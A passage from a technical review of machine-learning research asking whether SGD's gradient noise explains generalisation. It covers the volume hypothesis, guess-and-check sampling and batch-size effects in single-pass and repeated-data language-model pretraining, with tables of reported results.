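These runs lasted only 300 updates, and the network without noise was still far from fitting its training data. Extra noise could easily slow its training further, whatever its effect on a fully trained network. A more informative test would add noise to the clipped run, which had already reached SGD's training loss and was less than two points behind in accuracy.

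The shape of the noise matters as well as its strength. In *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) point out that SGD's noise is the product of a matrix of every training example's gradient and a list of random weights that set how much each example counts in a given step. In ordinary SGD, most of the weights are zero because most examples are not in the batch. Other random weights can produce noise with the same covariance.

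In the four-example problem, the gradients at the minimum are 3, 1, −1 and −3. Multiplying each by an independent random number with mean 1 and variance 4, then averaging, gives a result with mean 0 and variance 5. SGD with a batch size of 1 has the same mean and variance, but here every example contributes to every step. Like SGD's noise, this noise would disappear at the minimum if the four targets were equal, whereas additive noise with a variance of 5 would keep moving the parameters away from a perfect fit.

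Wu, Hu and colleagues found that kinds of noise other than SGD's can also regularise full-batch GD effectively, and that a variant of their method helps large-batch training. This agrees with the experiments in which Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance matched SGD, and with Hoffer and colleagues, who succeeded with random multipliers on each example. Uniform Gaussian noise, however, helped HaoChen and colleagues' large-batch network very little. Noise seems to help when it follows the gradients of individual examples, which the block penalty also uses.

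*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) found that SGD reached minima with higher entropy (roughly, a larger volume of parameters with low loss) than GD with white noise or no noise. Among solutions with the same training error, those with higher entropy had lower test error. But if solutions with lower test error do occupy more of the parameter space, even a method that ignores gradients might tend to find them.

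### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility with a procedure called "guess and check". It repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. The procedure uses no gradients, so neither SGD's noise nor gradient descent itself can explain why the resulting networks generalise.

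Their explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more space than those that do not. They tested it on LeNet, a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters, using two classes of images and between 2 and 32 training examples. This network can fit the training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Networks found by random guessing nevertheless had test accuracy similar to that of SGD-trained networks with similar training losses.

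In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does much better if the networks are not first grouped by loss, because most guessed networks have higher losses. They scaled the weights to a standard size before measuring the loss, because otherwise larger weights alone could lower the loss of a network that classifies every example correctly.

Guess and check is practical only for tiny problems. A rule that labels images by tossing a coin would fit 16 examples from two classes about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 examples about once in 4 billion. Random networks have different odds, but the number of attempts they need also grows exponentially with the number of examples. For larger datasets, Chiang and colleagues used methods that make small random changes and keep the improvements. These also generalised about as well as SGD, but the researchers do not treat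 them as direct support for the volume hypothesis because they search for solutions rather than sample them at random.

### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that much of the agreement between SGD and guess and check came from initial weights that were poor for SGD. They trained 2,000 LeNets with each method to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. When the initial weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiments, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check was unaffected.

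Large initial weights make the network's outputs large. As soon as the network classifies an example correctly, the loss on that example is close to zero and its gradient nearly vanishes, so training stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some examples. Standard initial weights keep the gradients large enough for SGD to continue moving the boundary away from them. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number does not change which class LeNet predicts.

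Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and this further training nearly always improved test accuracy. Wider networks generalised better with SGD but not with guessing, while extra depth tended to hurt both methods on these tiny datasets.

These results show that gradient training can find much better solutions than a typical random fit. They do not isolate the effect of gradient noise, because Peleg and Hein used batches of two and did not compare them with full-batch training.

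### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether SGD finds particular solutions about as often as random sampling would. They could use larger training sets because they approximated random sampling instead of guessing. Random weights, conditioned on fitting the training data, follow a Bayesian posterior distribution. For very wide networks, a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of random functions, describes this distribution well enough for researchers to sample from it.

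In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times from different starts and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label those images, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the results from both SGD and the Gaussian process. Individual labellings also appeared about as often under both methods, usually within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

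Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of good generalisation and the optimiser has a secondary effect. Changing the batch size altered how often Adam found each labelling, but changing the learning rate could compensate, as the linear scaling rule suggests.

The small test set makes the agreement look more remarkable than it is. Any two methods that average fewer than two mistakes on 100 examples will usually produce one of the 5,051 labellings with at most two mistakes, out of about 10³⁰ possible labellings. The two methods also tended to make the same mistakes, which is stronger evidence of a real similarity. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it may miss features that narrower networks learn.

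Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy training method, would sample from it in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. SGD has the same problem, and its distribution differs from the posterior on small scales.

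### Random solutions with more data

Studies of the volume hypothesis have disagreed partly because they used very different amounts of data. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that the most common kind of solution had much higher test accuracy than a typically trained network. In many of the models tested in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), the most common solutions generalised at least as well as those found by highly tuned SGD. That study used much larger datasets than Peleg and Hein, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026).

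Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images from ten classes. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time, rather than guessing whole networks until one fits. The walk avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, and the avoidance is adjusted until it visits all combinations equally often. They could then work out how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it. The largest calculation took 645 hours.

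The table gives test accuracy in per cent for their base network. The random column shows the most common accuracy among networks that fit every training image.

| Data | Training images | Random | Full-batch GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
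| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the data grew, but with 600 images it was still between 5 and 14 points across all the networks. In the deeper network, however, SGD's advantage grew slightly between 300 and 600 images on both datasets. The trend suggests that random solutions might catch up with enough data, but doesn't prove it. Networks with binary weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

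In the last two columns, which are more relevant to gradient noise, full-batch GD had a higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and training-set size, although the difference was often within the variation between runs. Both methods used Adam with the same learning rate, which was not tuned separately for each, so this is not a careful test of whether noise hurts. But the advantage of gradient training over random sampling here did not depend on mini-batch noise.

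### When a random fit provably generalises

Theory supports a limited version of the volume hypothesis. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study networks of rectified linear units with width W and depth D, whose weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can already explain the data. The large network can contain a copy of the small one in a vast number of ways, because many of its other weights can vary freely without changing the output. These copies take up so much space that a random fit probably generalises. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its chance of a wrong prediction on a new example is at most

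wdWD/n

where n is the number of training examples. Doubling the width of the large network only doubles the bound, even though it roughly quadruples the number of weights. A similar guarantee holds when some training labels are wrong, but it weakens as their number grows.

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000. This is far smaller than the large network's roughly 9 million weights, but still too large for the bound to guarantee anything for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, even before including the omitted factors. Madhow and Wang also note that nobody could feasibly run the sampling procedure. Their theorem shows that good generalisation need not depend on the optimiser, but leaves open whether it does in ordinary networks.

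Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on the network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a model multiplies several weight matrices to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. The unknown matrix has low rank, meaning a few simple patterns make up all its entries.

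As the factors become wider, guess and check does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. With two wide factors and no nonlinear operation between them, for example, the entries of the product behave almost like independent random numbers, so fitting some of them gives little information about the others. Adding depth has the opposite effect, because one pattern tends to dominate a product of many random matrices, which favours low-rank solutions. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can then generalise perfectly in the limit.

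In these experiments, gradient descent from a small initialisation generalised well in both wide and deep models. Each step used the loss on all the measurements, so the wide models needed gradient descent to generalise, but not gradient noise.

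## Gradient noise in single-pass and repeated-data training

Most of the experiments so far trained repeatedly on a small set of images. Large language models have usually trained on so much text that they see most of it only once. In experiments with fresh data, small batches have saved computation but have not produced better solutions. However, computing power is growing faster than the supply of new text, so developers may have to reuse their data. A study from October 2026 suggests that small batches help again when data is reused, probably because their noise limits overfitting.

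### What changes when every example is new

In single-pass training, as in the convex theorems on fresh examples, the parameters do not yet depend on a batch when it arrives. The batch's average loss therefore matches the true loss (the expected loss on new data) apart from sampling error, so there is almost no generalisation gap. With repeated data, the training loss can fall well below the true loss.

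Noise could help even in a single pass. The true loss of a neural network is not convex, so noise could lead training to a region where that loss is lower.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, proved that gradient noise cannot help on a quadratic loss if the noise is Gaussian with constant strength. The average position of SGD at every step is the same as that of noiseless gradient descent, and stronger noise can only raise the expected loss. Suppose the one-parameter problem from the first section receives fresh targets with mean 4 and variance 5 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected loss settles 0.13 above its minimum for a batch size of 1, and 0.013 above it for a batch size of 10.

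### Fresh and repeated data at equal steps

Vyas and colleagues trained three neural networks in both the single-pass and repeated-data settings and compared batch sizes after equal numbers of steps.

| Network | Fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNeXt-T, an image network | ImageNet, 10 passes with random augmentation | About 128,000 ImageNet images |
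| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of C4 |

With repeated data, the test loss at first followed the fresh-data curves, then levelled off. Large batches levelled off at a higher loss than small batches. With fresh data, large batches had the lower loss throughout. The ImageNet experiment only approximates single-pass training, since the network saw altered versions of each image ten times.

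Comparing batch sizes at equal steps does not account for the extra data that larger batches use. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images processed rather than steps, larger batches did worse with both fresh and repeated data.

The ResNet-18 and GPT-2-small experiments used the same learning rate at every batch size. This gives the repeated-data runs the same weakness as the 2016 comparison, because a larger batch then has a lower temperature. In the fresh-data runs, tuning the learning rate might have helped either large or small batches. Large batches could perhaps have used larger steps, while GPT-2-small's constant learning rate kept the noise in small-batch training from dying down.

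### Enlarging the batch partway through

With fresh data, large batches could outperform small ones because they lead to a better region that small batches never reach, or because both follow much the same course and noise holds the small-batch run back. To distinguish between these explanations, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64 for 2,880 steps and then switched to 512.

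When the small-batch run switched to a batch size of 512, its loss fell sharply and then almost exactly followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted to the right. The small-batch run had been on the same path, which the paper calls the "golden path", but further back. Switching from the large batch size to the small one after 960 steps made the loss jump and then follow a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

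Two networks can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also compared the probabilities that the networks gave to each possible answer. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m with a batch size of 32 for 1,500 steps, then switched to 512. At the same loss, its distance from a network trained with 512 throughout was nearly the same as the distance between two networks trained with 512 throughout from different random seeds. The distance was clearly larger for a network that stayed at 32. The early noise therefore changed the average prediction about as much as a change of seed does.

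In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained language models on simplified datasets until they reached the lowest possible loss. Models with the same loss performed differently on later tasks, and the flatter ones did better. The researchers also proved that mini-batch noise favours flatter minima in language models. An ordinary single-pass run stops long before convergence, so it is unclear how much these results apply to it.

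### Why weight decay helps in a single pass

Vyas and colleagues argue that the single-pass result is not trivial, because a regulariser can help even when there is nothing to overfit. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, lowered the test loss in a single pass over CIFAR-5m, so noise might have helped too.

But weight decay may not be acting as a regulariser there. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2-small on web text and found that weight decay lowered the final training loss, while the generalisation gap was close to zero with or without it. With an optimiser like Adam, step length hardly depends on gradient size, so the same step changes the direction of a short weight vector more than that of a long one. Weight decay keeps the weight vector short, which raises the effective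 learning rate, roughly the learning rate divided by the vector's length.

To test this, they trained a model without weight decay, using a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the same effective rate. At full numerical precision, its loss curve matched the original throughout training. So the benefit came from better optimisation, which gives no reason to expect noise to have a regularising benefit in a single pass.

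D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay plays a different role when training data is repeated. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, and the noise fades as the loss falls. Weight decay prevents this growth. Combined with a large learning rate, it keeps the training loss higher, so the noise persists. In their experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, test error depended mainly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and was lowest when that product was near 0.005. They conjecture the link to noise but do not prove it.

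### Small batches at an equal number of tokens

One result seems at first to contradict the single-pass finding. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 30 million active parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned the learning rate and the optimiser's averaging periods at each batch size. All four optimisers they tried, including plain SGD, reached their lowest validation loss with the smallest batch.

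Earlier studies had found that very small batches did badly with Adam. Marek and colleagues blame a setting called β₂. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and β₂ is the share of the old average that it keeps at each step. At β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's influence halves in about 13.5 steps. That is about 6,900 sequences with a batch size of 512, but fewer than 14 with a batch size of 1. To keep the period constant in tokens, a change in batch size from B to B′ requires

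β₂′ = β₂^(B′/B)

This gives 0.9999 for a batch size of 1. In an earlier experiment, batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. When they repeated it with β₂ adjusted, the small batches did as well as the large ones.

For GPT-2-small, training with a batch size of 1 matched training with a batch size of 512 when both were tuned. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Adam with a batch size of 1 beat the standard recipe with a batch size of 512, but the standard recipe used its default settings.

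Small batches have an advantage because they allow more updates on the same number of tokens, and the benefit of those updates outweighs the noise while training is far from convergence. Since every token is new, a lower validation loss reflects more training progress rather than less overfitting. This is consistent with the comparison at equal steps, where small batches get no extra updates. Small batches also tolerated poorly chosen settings much better, which saves computation on tuning. However, batch sizes of 1 and 2 cut the use of the processors' capacity by roughly 30–70%.

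Small batches do not always give the lowest validation loss for the same number of training tokens. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained three models on C4 with about 20 tokens per parameter. They compared fixed batch sizes with a schedule that starts with a small batch and enlarges it as the parameters move away from their starting point. The table gives validation loss, with the batch size in brackets.

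| Parameters | Small batch | Large batch | Growing batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 (32) | 3.514 (512) | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 2.919 (32) | 2.871 (512) | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.685 (64) | 2.670 (2,048) | 2.633 |

The small batch beat the large one only for the smallest model. Fazla and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the small batch, which should have favoured it, but they kept β₂ at 0.95, which may have worsened its results. The growing batch did best every time. This fits the golden path hypothesis, under which a run can start with noisy steps that use little compute and remove the noise later without ending up in a worse place.

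The same study also trained image classifiers for many passes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small batches ended with the highest training loss and the lowest test loss, the usual pattern with repeated data. On ImageNet, the larger batch had the lower test loss after 90 passes, at 0.914 for a batch of 1,024 and 0.926 for a batch of 128. The ImageNet network was still far from memorising its training images. When data is repeated, noise may therefore help only once the model can fit the training set much better than it fits new data.

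### Pretraining on the same text many times

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited this text to 200 million tokens and found that adding passes over the data or parameters eventually raised the validation loss. For their largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead added a second prediction task with randomly masked input, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Both studies kept the batch size fixed.

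In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) varied the batch size for models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on a pool of 1 billion unique tokens in sequences of 4,096 tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the pool. The table gives the lowest loss on 100 million held-out tokens, with the number of passes in brackets.

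| Batch size (sequences) | 1.5 billion parameters | 474 million | 153 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.017 (20) | – | – |
| 32 | 3.001 (20) | 3.113 (32) | 3.350 (88) |
| 64 | 2.977 (20) | 3.093 (32) | 3.332 (112) |
| 128 | 2.998 (16) | 3.101 (40) | 3.341 (72) |
| 256 | 3.037 (12) | 3.102 (32) | 3.360 (48) |
| 512 | 3.124 (8) | 3.136 (24) | 3.416 (40) |

The best batch size was 64 for all three models. For the largest model, the loss was 0.147 lower with a batch of 64 than with a batch of 512, so the probability of the correct next token was about 14% lower on geometric average with the batch of 512. Published models of similar size used batches of 512 to 2,048 sequences. Two formulas fitted to single-pass training give recommended batch sizes 2.9 and 4.7 times as large as 64 for the same amount of computation.

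When Min repeated several of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs on three different pools of text, the losses had a standard deviation of at most about 0.003, and 64 was still the best batch size. The best batch size was less clear for the 474-million-parameter model, whose loss varied by less than 0.01 between batch sizes of 64 and 256.

### Lower training loss but higher validation loss

A model trained with large batches gets fewer updates per pass, so it may be undertrained. The largest model's validation loss after different numbers of passes shows that this is true only in the early passes.

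| Passes | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.420 | 3.397 | 4.000 |
| 4 | 3.147 | 3.108 | 3.224 |
| 8 | 3.066 | 3.029 | 3.124 |
| 12 | 3.034 | 2.996 | 3.198 |
| 20 | 3.017 | 2.977 | – |

After one pass, the run with batch size 512 had made about 480 updates, compared with about 3,800 for the run with batch size 64, and had much higher training and validation loss. Later, its training loss fell below that of the small-batch run, despite making only an eighth as many updates. Its validation loss was still higher and began to rise after eight passes, which too little training cannot explain. Min calls the pattern "consistent with weaker stochastic regularization", and it resembles the one Smith and colleagues found in image networks in 2020.

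The large batch still does better when training time is short. Its eight passes took about 3,800 updates and reached 3.124, while a single pass with a batch of 64 took as many updates and reached 3.397. The small batch needed up to four passes, or about 15,000 updates, to overtake the large one.

A batch of 16 had a higher validation loss than a batch of 64, even though its training loss was similar at first and lower later. More noise was therefore not always better. Min concludes that the extra updates led to overfitting. The experiments kept β₂ at 0.95, the setting that Marek and colleagues blame for poor results with small batches. But in Marek and colleagues' experiments, leaving β₂ unadjusted hindered optimisation, which would not explain a lower training loss.

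### Reshuffling and other regularisation

If small batches help by limiting overfitting, they should help less when something else already limits it. Min tested several changes to the 1.5-billion-parameter recipe, tuning each version separately.

The simplest change is to how the training program repeats the text. It can use the same batches in every pass, reshuffle the sequences into new batches, or repack the documents. Repacking joins the documents in a new order before cutting the text into sequences, so the sequences themselves change. The last version in the table also changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. It uses one matrix both to read and to predict tokens, and applies weight decay to that matrix too.

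| Recipe | Loss, batch of 64 | Loss, batch of 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches in every pass | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Reshuffled sequences | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| Repacked documents | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| Repacked documents, shared and decayed embeddings | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

Each change helped large-batch training more than small-batch training, and together they more than halved the difference between the two. Reshuffling mattered more here than in Geiping and colleagues' image experiments, where SGD did almost as well with the same batches in every epoch. Most of the improvement from the embedding changes came from the weight decay, since sharing the matrix made little difference by itself.

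Under the final recipe, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128 for the two smaller models but stayed at 64 for the largest. Min attributes this increase to the stronger regularisation, which makes gradient noise less useful. The best batch size also tended to rise with the amount of unique text. Tuning ordinary weight decay mattered more for large batches. With a batch size of 64, the value that was best after one pass remained the best to the end.

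### Whether noise causes the difference

Min describes noise only as the "likely" reason for the small-batch advantage. The training losses show that large batches overfit sooner, but not why, because batch size changes several things at once.

Weight decay is one of these. AdamW, the version of Adam that Min used, shrinks the weights at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. At the selected settings, these fractions add up over one pass to about 1.1 for a batch of 64 and 0.29 for a batch of 512. Weaker decay could by itself cause earlier overfitting. Min tuned the weight decay for this reason, and the search included values about three times as strong, so weaker decay is probably not the whole explanation.

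The strength of the noise is itself uncertain. Under the square-root rule for Adam, it depends on the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size. The learning rates selected for the largest model were 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 for batches of 16, 64 and 512. By this measure, the noise was equally strong for 16 and 64 and only about 30% weaker for 512, which is a small difference to account for such a large effect. However, the rule assumes that noise dominates each batch's gradient, which is less likely for large batches. It also assumes that β₂ changes with the batch size, but β₂ stayed the same.

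Overfitting on repeated data also has causes other than weak gradient noise. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, derive a late rise in test loss for a simplified model trained by gradient flow, which has no gradient noise. In their theory, the growing part of the error differs between trained models, so averaging the predictions of several models reduces it. Averaging also reduced the late rise in their language-model experiments.

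Adding noise to large-batch training would test the explanation more directly. Min tried this with "structured" gradient noise, similar to a method that had worked for Hoffer and colleagues in image networks, but the gradients repeatedly spiked and training never became stable. The attempt therefore neither supports nor refutes the explanation. Shrinking the batch during training did not improve the trade-off between training time and loss.

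The DiLoCo method gave a more promising result. It trains several copies of the model for 32 steps, each on its own smaller batches, before combining their changes, so each copy trains with noisier gradients than the combined batch would give. Compared with ordinary large-batch training for the same number of steps, DiLoCo did not consistently lower validation loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, by about 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points. If that holds up, validation loss alone may understate the benefit of small-batch updates, as Liu and colleagues' earlier results would suggest.
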